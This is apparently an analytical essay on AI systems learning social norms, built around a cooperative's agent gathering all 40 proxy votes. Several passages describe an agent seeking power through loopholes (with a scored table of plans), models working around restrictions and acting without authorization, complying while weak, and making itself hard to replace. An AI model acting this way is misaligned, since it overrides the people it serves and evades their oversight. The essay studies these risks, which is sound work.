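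An agent that learned this way might treat the falsified approvals as a common mistake. It could weigh what the buyers do against the written rule, the auditors' questions and the buyers' own unease, and conclude that the practice is wrong even though everyone in the department does it.

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a third reviewer objected that language has no single correct usage, since the standards of journalism and fiction, for example, often conflict. They also noted that if any feedback may be wrong, the system needs feedback about how to interpret feedback, which may be wrong too, and so on. Demski treats this as an open problem.

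Language may also be a poor model for legitimacy, because usage eventually determines what is correct in a language. English speakers once said "a napron", but enough of them misheard it as "an apron" that "apron" became the correct word. If legitimacy worked this way, a family that took over a garden by threats would become entitled to it once enough people got used to the arrangement. Demski's approach helps an agent distinguish a group's standards from its lapses, but it doesn't show that the standards are justified.

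### What people would agree to

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on contractualism when they propose that AI systems should meet standards agreed on by the people they affect. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that a principle is justified if nobody could reasonably reject it when people have to justify themselves to one another. Zhi-Xuan therefore wants AI systems to align with what people would agree to after this kind of reasoning, not just with the norms they have now.

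This gives the tenants an argument they lack if acceptance alone is enough to justify power. Their rent helps pay for repairs, so they have a reason to know how the owners spend the money. The owners would need a reason for secrecy that they could give the tenants. Wanting to avoid awkward questions wouldn't be a good enough reason, though protecting a neighbor's payment history might justify hiding part of the accounts.

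The approach is riskier when the agent itself stands to gain power. Suppose it correctly works out that all 40 households would agree to put it in charge if they thought carefully. A. John Simmons objects that theories of hypothetical consent confuse showing that an arrangement would be good with showing that particular people have placed themselves under it. In his view, only actual consent can show that they have. By that standard, the agent has a strong case to present at the next meeting, but no authority until the members vote to grant it. Zhi-Xuan would similarly have AI systems propose changes to norms and let people decide whether to approve them.

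Contractualists also have to specify when agreement counts. If a bare majority is enough, 60 percent of a group could agree to exploit the other 40 percent. If everyone has to agree, one stubborn member could block any rule. Requiring people to be reasonable avoids both results, but much then depends on who decides what is reasonable. An AI system that made this judgment would have considerable power of its own.

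### Living together without agreement

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same values. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise let people with different values manage their conflicts. They therefore think an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting, and that different communities should be able to adapt it to their own norms.

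They also doubt that people can separate moral principles from local customs as cleanly as Olson's argument requires. A group may punish violations of both in the same way, and people inside a culture can't easily tell which of their rules other cultures share. Olson, however, cites research in which even young children judged that the wrongness of a moral violation depends less on what an authority permits than the wrongness of breaking a convention does. These claims could both be true if children reliably distinguish morality from convention but learn from their own culture which acts belong in each category.

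Leibo and colleagues worry less about whether each holder of power is entitled to it than about whether any person, AI system or coalition could gain enough to overwhelm everyone else. They want many overlapping centers of authority that can monitor and sanction one another. Their view would count against letting the cooperative's agent control both the fund and the votes, even if every member approved. Overlapping authority would also limit the damage from mistakes about legitimacy, since someone could still correct them.

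But a workable arrangement can be unjust. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that stability may come from coercion or inertia as well as from perceived legitimacy. Their 2024 paper notes that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that a sense of what is appropriate can stop people from discussing politics and finding out how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. They deny that any objective standard sorts appropriate norms into good and bad ones, and they answer the charge of relativism by saying that their aim is the practical one of keeping conflicts from spiraling out of control. That aim gives less reason to oppose a cruel regime that is secure than one whose cruelty is likely to start a civil war.

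In practice, they allow some limits. They support condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, but as a principle that people defend because it protects coexistence, not as a timeless truth. They also suggest that the company providing a general AI model could keep basic safety guardrails while communities adapted the rest. An agent built this way might behave much like one with Olson's fixed principles. Communities that disagreed with those limits would still be subject to them, and the company would need a better justification for setting them than having built the model.

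## Why learned norms may not cover new kinds of power

Suppose the cooperative's agent writes to all 40 households at once and asks each for its proxy at the next meeting. It knows which households worry about the roof and which worry about the monthly charge, and it tailors its argument to each. Within a minute, everyone has read and signed the form, giving the agent every vote in the building.

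Each proxy is valid. The bylaws don't limit how many one holder may collect, because no person could gather so many so fast. A neighbor who spent ten minutes at each door would need almost seven hours, probably spread over several evenings. By the second evening people would be talking about it, and somebody might start collecting proxies for the other side. The members never wrote a rule to protect that delay and may not have noticed that they relied on it.

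An agent that had learned every norm in the building could still get this case wrong, for four reasons. Past conduct may contain no evidence about the act. A norm may work only as long as everyone who follows it has human limits. The agent may be searching for gaps in the norms it has learned. Technology may change faster than the members can respond.

### Acts that nobody could have performed

No member has ever been able to collect 40 proxies in a minute, so its absence is no evidence of a norm against it. The robot had a similar problem with the vase far from Alice's route. Watching more buildings for longer wouldn't help, and neither would watching for sanctions, since members can't punish an act that nobody has committed.

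The agent may not notice that it has no evidence. Suppose members have given one another 200 proxies over the years, mostly before holidays, and nobody has objected. If the agent describes its plan as collecting valid proxies, it has 200 precedents, and a simple learner with a uniform prior would put the chance of an objection to the next one at 1 in 202. It has no precedents if it describes the same plan as collecting every vote in the building within a minute. Both descriptions are accurate, and the minutes don't show which one the members would care about.

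The answer then depends on the default the designers chose, not on anything learned from the cooperative. The robot that Tan and colleagues taught about ownership would go ahead, because it allows anything that no norm forbids. Scheutz and Little's learner would refuse, because it has never seen anyone do this.

### Norms that rely on human limits

In other cases a norm exists and the agent has learned it correctly, but the norm works only because people are slow, get tired and can talk to only a few others at a time. The permission to collect proxies is probably like this. It lets people who are away vote, and it is harmless as long as even the most energetic member in the building can collect only five or six.

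Zhi-Xuan proposed in a talk that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, objected that our rules are meant for humans, with human habits, morals and limitations, and work only among other humans. Steiner expected the rules to fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses had studied humans to find out what each rule achieved. As an example, Steiner suggested that norms about lobbying may depend on a certain balance between people's ability to persuade and their ability to resist persuasion, which AI systems could upset. Steiner conceded that the example was imperfect, because those norms don't work very well now.

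Some evidence suggests that the balance is shifting. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with access to basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Neither result suggests that an AI system could talk 40 households into whatever it wants. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and an agent that is only somewhat more persuasive than a good canvasser can hold all 40 conversations at once.

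A reader of Shah's post on following norms imagined a more extreme case, in which people have a strong norm that anyone may say whatever they like and that it's good to say things others find interesting. Among humans this does little harm, because people can only make what they say a little more interesting than usual. An AI system that followed the same norm with superhuman skill might produce something so gripping that people couldn't turn away. Shah agreed that this could be a problem and thought a milder version already exists, since the media amplify controversy more than truth.

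More evidence about human behavior can make this kind of failure worse, because every harmless proxy the agent observes makes it more confident in a permission that was safe only when people used it.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, doubted that anyone could design better norms in time. Zhi-Xuan had drawn encouragement from Confucian ideas about social roles, but Dai saw Chinese history as a reason for doubt. When industrialized European powers challenged China, it failed to design new roles and institutions that could cope, and after decades of conflict it adopted a form of government that, in Dai's view, caused massive suffering. Social science has improved since then, but Dai thought the problem had also become harder, because change is faster and AI systems have values and abilities outside the human range, which makes past evidence and intuitions much less useful.

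Zhi-Xuan replied to Steiner that the objection applies strongly only once AI services run most of the economy. Until then, people will mostly use AI systems to help with existing tasks, which existing laws and norms, or extensions of them, can govern. If that goes well, people can control the move to a more automated economy and adjust their norms as they go. Zhi-Xuan called this a big "if" and accepted that a sharper transition would make Steiner's concerns very relevant, but thought that learning everyone's preferences would then be even harder than learning norms. Even if one company built a transformative system first, Zhi-Xuan would still want the company to introduce it gradually, into roles that people already understand and govern well.

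This reply helps with the cooperative's agent as long as the agent is only a bookkeeper. Bookkeepers don't canvass for votes, so an agent that kept to the role wouldn't ask for proxies. But suppose the members also make it their secretary, an old and well-understood role that includes sending out proxy forms. The agent performs this ordinary duty much faster and more persuasively than any secretary before it, and ends up with control of the building. Restricting an AI system to the tasks of a familiar role may therefore not limit how much power it gains from them.

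### Searching for what the rules leave open

The agent might have collected the proxies just by doing its job well, with no interest in power. An agent that wants control of the fund is more dangerous because it will look for cases its rules don't cover.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work about AI alignment, describes how AI systems tend to respond to a ban on their highest-ranked plan by switching to the most similar plan the ban doesn't cover. In its example, programmers build an AI system to make people happy. The system helps with chores until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and the system considers cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedules, and it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign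 so that people take it voluntarily. Each penalty seems to work until the system becomes a little more capable.

The cooperative's norms could fail in the same way. Say the agent wants quick control of the fund and scores its options accordingly:

| Plan | Score | What the members do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the treasurer's password | 10 | Forbid it |
| Collect proxies that members sign unread | 9.8 | Require members to confirm that they have read the form |
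| Persuade all 40 households to sign | 9.7 | Limit each holder to three proxies |
| Persuade ten members to collect three proxies each and vote as it advises | 9.5 | Nothing yet |
| Ask the next meeting to decide, without lobbying anyone | 6 | Welcome it |

Three new rules have lowered the agent's score by half a point. The members have made it change its method three times without making honesty more attractive to it.

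According to Arbital, this is likely when a system searches for whatever serves its goal, has too many options for anyone to describe all the bad ones, and doesn't fully understand what people value. In tic-tac-toe, designers could safely forbid the center square because they can check that no other square does the same job, but nobody can check every way of influencing a vote. When the law closes a profitable loophole, people with a strong interest in the outcome likewise often find another practice that barely complies.

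The search also makes small errors in a learned norm much more serious. Suppose an agent's version of a norm wrongly permits one bad plan in a thousand. An agent that isn't looking for power would seldom come across such a plan. But a power-seeking agent that compared a million bad plans would find about a thousand that its norm permits, and it would pick whichever gave it the most control.

A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that reasonable designers would build such a system. The commenter thought that maximizing one thing and patching the bad results with penalties was so obviously doomed that the argument mainly counts against that design. On this view, an agent that cared about keeping the members in charge would have no reason to look for a fourth plan. The reply on the page was that sufficiently advanced systems will probably search a wide range of options for the best one, whatever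 their designers call the method.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI system's rule-like motivations don't have to resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. On that view, the agent's norms only need to cover the abuses open to it, not every imaginable one. This is easier to achieve, but the set of dangerous situations grows as the agent becomes faster and more persuasive. The essay also acknowledges that its argument doesn't resolve the worry about unblocked strategies for systems that have some long-term goals of their own.

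Shah listed this as a pitfall of norm-following, along with the difficulty of expressing norms as an objective to optimize, which most current methods require. When asked how pessimistic this made him, he said it was too early to tell. He thought a system would very likely find a way around norms that stayed fixed. If the norms keep evolving, he thought things might be fine, but they would have to evolve as fast as the world changes.

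### When technology changes faster than norms

Human groups often can't meet Shah's condition. People tend to learn what a technology does only after others have started using it, and then they have to agree on a response. National laws can take years. The cooperative is quicker, since its members could limit proxies at their next annual meeting. But if the agent acquires new abilities at random times during the year, the members will wait six months on average to vote on each one. An emergency meeting might cut the wait to two weeks, which is still much longer than the minute the agent needs to act.

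Some of this delay comes from the agent's own slowness to learn new rules. Hadfield argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, and that AI systems should adapt as human normative systems change. An agent built that way would respect a new limit on proxies as soon as the members adopted it, but would have no such limit to respect before then.

Even if norms kept pace with new kinds of power on average, they could still come too late in some cases, because some gaps in the rules let whoever exploits them block the fix. A treasurer who discovers that she can claim taxi fares costs the cooperative a few hundred euros before someone closes the gap. But if the agent discovers that the rules let it hold 40 proxy votes, it can use them to vote down the proposal to limit proxies.

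### Assistants that hold people to their past values

AI systems could also slow changes in norms that people need. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modeled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that both learns and influences their values. Values and living conditions are represented as points in an abstract space. People do better when their values are closer to those that suit current conditions. These conditions either drift steadily or change suddenly.

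At every step, a person's values shift slightly at random. They also move toward the average values of the person's social contacts, toward whatever suits current conditions as the person learns from experience, and toward the assistant's picture of the person. The assistant then moves its picture part of the way toward the person's present values. Because this picture is a running average of the past, the assistant always pulls people back toward the values they used to hold.

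For one person under steadily changing conditions, their equations imply that the person's values trail behind by this number of steps:

$$\text{lag}=\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $w$ is how fast the person learns from experience, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant influences the person, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength" because, they reason, people trust a well-aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more. In the model, a higher fixed $\alpha$ always increases the lag, and they prove that it also increases the combined error of the person and the assistant.

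Tomašev and colleagues also considered conditions that partly follow people's values, as institutions do. The assistants then slow down both institutions and people, which the researchers call double stagnation. The table uses their formulas and default values ($w = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.1$), and assumes that institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience.

| Assistant's influence ($\alpha$) | Steps by which a person's values trail | Pace of institutional change, compared with institutions that ignore people's values |
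|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 1/6 |

Sudden changes had a similar effect in simulations. The stronger the assistants' influence, the longer a population of 1,000 people took to regain 90 percent of its earlier well-being. After an extreme change, a population with weak influence ($\alpha=0.1$) recovered quickly, while one with strong influence ($\alpha=0.5$) stayed badly adapted. People in the second population kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants were also out of date and still agreed with them.

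The remedy that worked best in the model was both to weaken the assistant's influence whenever a person fell behind and to have it update its picture faster. Weakening the influence alone left the assistant with an old picture that pulled the person back later. A real assistant couldn't measure how far someone's values were from the ones that suited current conditions, so designers would have to find indirect signs of that gap.

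These results come from equations and simulated people, and the researchers chose how strongly the assistants influence those people, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is. The model also assumes that conditions always change in the direction people ought to follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights, and that attachment to past values might protect people when change is harmful.

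That limitation matters a lot for norms about power. If every household had an assistant that remembered the household's relaxed attitude to proxies, the members might take longer to see that they needed a limit. But if the agent were gradually persuading the members that it should run the building, the same assistants would slow the persuasion. An assistant that adapted quickly would help the members in the first case and the agent in the second.

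### Knowing a norm and obeying it

An agent that had learned a suitable, up-to-date norm might still break it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behavior significantly less severe than some earlier cybersecurity incidents.

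Not all of these cases show a model knowingly breaking a norm. A model that works around a restriction must have noticed it, but may have mistaken it for a technical fault. Scobee and Sastry's learner doesn't distinguish a bylaw from a software block, and an agent that treated both as mere obstacles would look for a way past either. People usually understand that a locked door may also indicate who should go in.

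Other evidence is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. When Anthropic assessed the earlier incidents, it altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still went ahead. In the incidents themselves, however, the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that in a small share of them, agents acted without authorization, or reasoned that they shouldn't do something and then quietly did it.

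Tests may exaggerate the problem. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. Zhang's sessions were ordinary work, but some of Anthropic's cases came from evaluations, so they may overstate how often models behave this way in ordinary work.

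GPT-5.6 Sol mostly obeyed NormGym's norms once it knew them, but obeying them was always to its advantage. In Anthropic's cases, the restriction stood in the way of finishing the model's task. An agent's record of obeying norms when it gives up little by doing so is weak evidence about whether it will obey a norm that obstructs something it is trying hard to achieve.

Someone who heard Zhi-Xuan's proposal raised a more troubling possibility, that a system might comply while it is weak and stop once it has enough power to do as it likes. Zhi-Xuan replied that the proposal was about which standard AI systems should meet. Zhi-Xuan added that getting a system to really adopt the standard is still important, but was less worried about this than many people in the field. A system that complied only while it was weak could learn norms perfectly and use that knowledge to work out when it could safely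 stop obeying them.

More evidence about the members would not fix that. Before the agent sends out its forms, the treasurer could ask it whether the members would mind if it held every vote in the building. If it wrongly predicts that they wouldn't mind, it needs to learn more about them. If it predicts that they would object and sends the forms anyway, the treasurer should take away its access to the mailing list.

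## Ways to extend norms to cases without precedent

To answer the treasurer, the agent has to predict what the members would think of something none of them has ever seen. Their history includes 200 ordinary proxies but no case in which one holder collected all 40 within a minute. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend a known norm to a new case. These range in effort from using only the rules the agent already has to holding a meeting, and they don't all lead to the same answer about the 40 proxies.

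### A default for acts that no rule mentions

A closure rule is a default for acts that no known rule mentions. Natural liberty permits all such acts, while residual prohibition forbids them. An agent that wants to obey the rules needs a default like this to tell whether it may do something they don't mention.

People seem to infer whether an act not covered by the rules is allowed from the kind of rules they learn. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people sets of rules and then asked about acts that the rules left out. People who had learned only prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was permitted, while people who had learned only permissions tended to infer that everything else was prohibited. The inference from permissions was weaker, and in two of the studies, with 114 and 49 participants, the permission group's answers did not differ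 significantly from chance. In another study, with 93 participants, people who had learned both kinds of rule answered much more like the prohibition group than like the permission group.

The likely explanation is that learners expect teachers to choose their examples helpfully. One participant reasoned that if a certain barn had been off limits, there would have been a rule about it. The experiments didn't involve AI systems, but if a model learns in a similar way, a long list of forbidden uses could teach it that any use not on the list is allowed.

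Gaus and Nichols favor natural liberty because open societies constantly produce new circumstances, and people can explore them better if they don't need permission first. They also discuss a worry, which they find in Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo, that this default favors liberty over equality and justice without needing to be justified. The worry seems serious where power is concerned, because anyone who finds an unforbidden way to control the repair fund may go ahead, and those who object have to make the case against it.

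Natural liberty can also miss unwritten norms. In a 1981 cricket match, New Zealand could tie with Australia only by hitting the last ball over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain had the bowler roll it along the grass, which made that impossible. Gaus and Nichols note that officials judged this to be within the rules, yet it caused a furor that drew in the Australian prime minister.

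In the cooperative, natural liberty would let the agent collect the 40 proxies. Even residual prohibition might allow this, because the bylaws permit proxies. A closure rule determines whether a new act is allowed, but the agent must first recognize that the act is new.

Designers could combine both defaults, giving an agent natural liberty in ordinary matters, such as how to lay out the accounts, and residual prohibition for anything that would greatly increase its own control. The agent could use the formula of Turner and colleagues to predict when an act would bring a large gain in power, even if the act looks familiar, though the formula doesn't distinguish legitimate gains from illegitimate ones. The agent would then need a rule that clearly authorized the gain, and a general permission to use proxies wouldn't be enough. This approach would fail if the agent underestimated how much power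 an act would bring, or if it gained the same amount of power through many small steps.

### What a permission is for

Zhi-Xuan wants AI systems to understand the functions that norms serve, so that they can apply the norms to new situations. The agent needs to know the rule and have a theory of why people have it. For example, the members may have allowed proxies so that people who are away could still have a say, in which case an agent that casts 40 votes as it pleases defeats the purpose. If they allowed proxies because meetings kept falling short of the quorum of 20 households, the same agent serves the purpose, since 40 votes is double the quorum.

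The minutes may support both readings, and the founders may have disagreed. An agent that wants the votes also has a reason to prefer the second reading. Purposes are therefore most useful where they are well documented, or where every plausible purpose leads to the same answer.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

People sometimes judge a new act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a story about 20 people on holiday who fish in a lake. A powerful new hook comes on the market. If one or two people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

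Among participants, 76 percent found it acceptable for John to use the hook when none of the others wanted it, compared with 44 percent when all of the others wanted it but were holding back to protect the fish. John's fishing would do no harm in either case, and his community had no rule against the hook.

Participants might have inferred a norm from the others' restraint. To check, Levine and colleagues wrote two versions in which the neighbors avoided the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. When widespread use of the hook would destroy the fish, 51 percent of participants accepted John's plan. When it would do no harm, 93 percent did. The neighbors behaved the same way in both versions, so an observer who only watched them would not have been able to tell the versions apart.

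The researchers' model gives the probability that someone will judge an act acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n))+\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who would do it if they felt free to, and $U(n)$ is everyone's total welfare if they did. The number $\tau$ is how much the difference in welfare affects the judgment, and $\beta$ is a general leaning toward or against acceptance. With $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0$, the probability of acceptance is 0.95 if two people want the hook and their using it would raise total welfare by 3 points. It is 0.05 if 20 people want it and the collapse would lower total welfare by 3 points.

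Counting only those who want to act avoids the absurd conclusion that dentistry is wrong because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist. Most people wouldn't become dentists even if they felt free to.

The answer about the proxies depends on which freedom the agent imagines everyone having:

| Freedom that the agent imagines | Who would use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Members may collect their neighbors' proxies | A few members, who get five or six each | Meetings work as before, so the act seems acceptable |
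| Members may have AI assistants collect every proxy they can | Perhaps ten households | The most persuasive assistant decides every vote, so the act seems wrong |
| The cooperative's own agent may collect every proxy | One agent | The same as if only this agent acted |

The third description fits the case most closely, but universalization adds nothing here. The cooperative has only one such agent, so it makes no difference whether "everyone" feels free to act. The agent would have to recognize that it could do harm alone. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the description is a general problem. When John uses the hook on July 17, the principle could be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on July 17.

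For AI systems, however, "everyone" can include copies. If a thousand other buildings run the same model with similar instructions, the copies will probably reach the same conclusion, so imagining that they all feel free to act is close to predicting what will happen. If one building's agent took every vote, the building could go to court, but the courts might not cope with a thousand such cases in the same week. Collecting proxies would then resemble using the fishing hook, which is fairly harmless if one person does it but disastrous if many do.

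Zhi-Xuan conjectures that seeking unlimited power generally fails this kind of test, because agents that all sought it would use up shared resources or end up in damaging conflict. The idea draws on the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which a fisher should catch 10 percent more only if she would want everyone else to catch 10 percent more as well. She needs to consider only her own interests, which is a weakness if one party is much stronger than the rest. For example, an agent that would still win every vote if all the members doubled their canvassing has little reason to object to everyone doing so.

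People's judgments are also divided. In a study that varied how many people wanted the hook, Levine and colleagues found that 55 percent of participants always accepted John's plan and 18 percent never did. The other 27 percent changed their answers, mostly when enough people wanted the hook that the fish would start to suffer. These figures exclude half of the 700 participants, who failed questions about the story. An agent that learned to predict the majority's verdict would accept John's plan, so designers who want it to universalize would have to choose that deliberately.

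### Simulating an agreement

An agent could instead try to work out what the affected people would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the contractualist ideal of a fair agreement among everyone affected. Because reaching one usually takes too much time and too many resources, they propose that AI systems choose among shortcuts, spending more effort when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

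The shortcuts differ in how much of the negotiation really happens and in how general its subject is:

| | One case | How much each person's welfare counts | General rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People negotiate | The people affected meet | Health bodies agree on weights for sharing scarce resources | Legislatures make rules |
| The system simulates them | Virtual bargaining | The system models how much people would feel a decision values them | Universalization |
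| The system reuses old results | Precedents | Stored weights, such as equal weight for all | Stored rules |

On this view, a rule is a stored agreement, and people interpret it by asking what the agreement was about. For example, a sign might restrict a road to emergency vehicles. A doctor carrying urgent supplies could reasonably use the road in an ordinary car, while an ambulance driver on a social visit probably shouldn't.

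Levine and colleagues offer one way to formalize the choice of shortcut:

$$\max_m\;\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

The system picks the method $m$ with the best expected result. The method leads to the arrangement $x_m$, and $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with having no agreement. $C$ is the burden of using the method, including computing time and the trouble of asking people.

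Multiplying the gains favors arrangements that benefit everyone. For example, if the agent holds every vote among three households, two gain 4 points each because their repairs go through quickly, while the third gains nothing. The total is 8, but the product is 0. If the agent may hold only a few proxies, each household gains 2 points. The total falls to 6, but the product rises to 8, so the limit on proxies scores higher.

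To decide about the 40 proxies, the agent would simulate a discussion among all the households. Each household may be happy to give the agent its own vote but unhappy to learn that the agent will hold everyone else's too. In a good simulation, the agent would tell the households this before asking what they think. They might then agree on a limit, or on proxies that state how the agent must vote.

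The agent could easily mispredict at least one household. If it has a 95 percent chance of predicting each household correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right about all 40 is only 13 percent. The agent also has to notice that the case calls for a simulation. If it sees 200 harmless precedents, it will probably consider the case routine and apply the stored rule that allows proxies.

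The formula also takes as given what would happen without an agreement. Suppose the agent has kept the accounts for so long that nobody else can. Without an agreement, bills would go unpaid, so the households would gain from almost any deal that kept the agent at work, even one that gave it their votes. An agent could therefore improve its bargaining position by making itself hard to replace. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but an agent can become hard to replace without any of these.

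To test the approach, they gave AI models 240 situations that an AI agent might face. In the easy half, following an ordinary rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule, and the person the rule protected would presumably consent. In one situation, the owner of a protected file on a shared drive couldn't be reached.

Models instructed to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computing. Those that first chose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computing. The researchers had labeled the right answers themselves using contractualist reasoning, so the experiment shows that instructions can get models to reason this way, but not that the people affected would accept the results.

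The hard cases resemble the use of the treasurer's password. The treasurer would probably have agreed to its use on the night of the burst pipe, and an agent that simulated her consent would be right to conclude this. But the same reasoning lets the agent exempt itself from a rule whenever it is confident that the rule's owner wouldn't mind. Mistakes about ordinary property usually do limited damage, but for control of the fund, the agent should probably need an actual answer from the treasurer or the members.

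### What the law has already had to decide

The agent could learn from case law how people have argued about misused proxies, disloyal managers and improper elections. Such disputes over power are rare in any one building, but courts hear them from many organizations over a long time. The parties argue about who had authority, what they disclosed and whether they abused a position, and the judges give reasons for their decisions.

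*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building AI systems around law. Such systems could obey the law, use lawyers' methods of interpretation, or borrow legal structures such as the employer-employee relationship. One advantage is that democratic legislatures and courts are more accountable to the public than the companies that write rules for AI systems. Kolt and colleagues regard legal alignment as a minimum standard that other approaches would supplement.

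The agent could start by looking for similar cases. Suppose a court once set aside an election because a company secretary had used the official mailing list to gather votes for herself. The agent's plan would also use an office to gain control, but the secretary was a person and took three weeks. The agent has to decide which of these features mattered to the court, and the judge's reasons may help. If the court objected to the misuse of an office, the ruling covers the agent's plan however fast the agent works.

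Lawyers also disagree about how to read a text. A textualist, who concentrates on the words, would probably find that the bylaws allow 40 proxies because they set no limit, but a purposivist, who considers what the rule is for, might not. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the choices designers have to make, and in this case it could decide the outcome.

Broad standards may work better than specific rules. Kolt and colleagues describe proposals to give AI systems a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which would require them to act strictly in their users' best interests. A loyal secretary wouldn't use the members' addresses to gain control over them, whether it collected five proxies or 40. The standard applies to the new case because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone can collect proxies. But the standard is also vague, so an agent that believed it would run the building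 best might think loyalty required it to take charge.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers a more concrete check. It limits the authority of employees and other representatives, and sometimes requires them to ask for clarification. The cooperative's agent could treat its instructions the same way, so that permission to send out proxy forms wouldn't allow it to vote on everyone's behalf.

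AI companies have started to write longer statements of principle for their models, but these also contain vague and conflicting terms. Kolt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance illustrates a principle like upholding fairness with only a few short scenarios. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on how to resolve the conflicts, a problem the 2026 version tries to correct. One recent study explored whether lawyers' rules of interpretation, together with government agencies' methods for refining regulations, could make such principles less ambiguous.

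An AI system could obey the laws that would apply if it were human. Kolt and colleagues use this idea to explain how a system might follow laws that don't formally bind it. Two American state laws on frontier AI already refer to conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. The approach works well for theft and fraud but badly for the proxies, because the system would be allowed to do something that is safe only within human limits.

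Lawmakers could avoid this by giving AI systems legal duties of their own, a proposal that Kolt and colleagues associate with Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues' 2025 work on law-following AI. A statute could then cap proxies at a lower number for AI systems than for people. But someone would have to foresee the problem, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the law often reacts too late to new technology. They also suggest that obeying laws written for humans could slow AI systems down, giving people more time to monitor them and step in. A law requiring each member to confirm a proxy in person might have this effect.

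The law's ability to change is also a risk. An agent that follows current law automatically follows every amendment, which is useful when the members adopt a limit on proxies. But an agent that already held all 40 votes could amend the bylaws to approve what it had done, and a law-abiding agent would then find nothing wrong. Kolt and colleagues expect legal alignment to help prevent AI systems from unlawfully subverting democratic institutions, but it offers much less protection against someone who first changes the rules by lawful means.

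### Asking the members

An agent can ask people how to handle a case without precedent. Zhi-Xuan suggests that AI systems should track their uncertainty about which norms are correct, and that this will often lead them to ask instead of acting on a best guess. Zhi-Xuan would also add a general rule requiring systems to get consent from the relevant decision-making body before revising a norm or acting under a new one.

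The general rule matters because an agent may be too confident to ask. Suppose the cooperative gains 10 points from the proxies if its members approve of the arrangement, and loses 200 if they would object. Asking first takes away 1 point because of the delay. If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an objection, acting without asking is worth −11 points on average and asking first is worth 8, so it should ask. But an agent that counts the 200 earlier proxies as precedents puts the chance at 1 in 202. Acting without asking is then worth 8.96 points and asking first is worth 8.95, so the agent doesn't ask. A fixed duty to ask about large gains in power would protect the members even when the agent had misjudged the odds.

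If the agent asked members a question every day, they would soon approve everything without reading it, and some decisions can't wait for a meeting. The duty to ask would therefore have to be narrow. It could exempt emergencies, but the agent can always wait before collecting the building's votes.

The proxies raise a harder problem because all 40 households said yes to a message designed to persuade them. If signatures are enough, the agent has unanimous consent. If it had used the same kind of message to ask for permission to collect the proxies, the households would probably have agreed to that too.

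*Full-Stack Alignment* calls for ways of representing values that distinguish changes people would endorse after reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. The agent could ask whether the households would still sign if they knew how it had chosen its arguments and how many others had signed. That question is useful, but someone other than the agent should answer it, because the agent has just persuaded 40 households to sign.

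Zhi-Xuan sees a related danger in systems that help people think about norms. Such a system may gain from steering people toward norms that are easier for it to satisfy, much as recommendation systems can shape what their users want. Zhi-Xuan therefore suggests separating the systems that propose changes to norms from the systems that have to comply with them.

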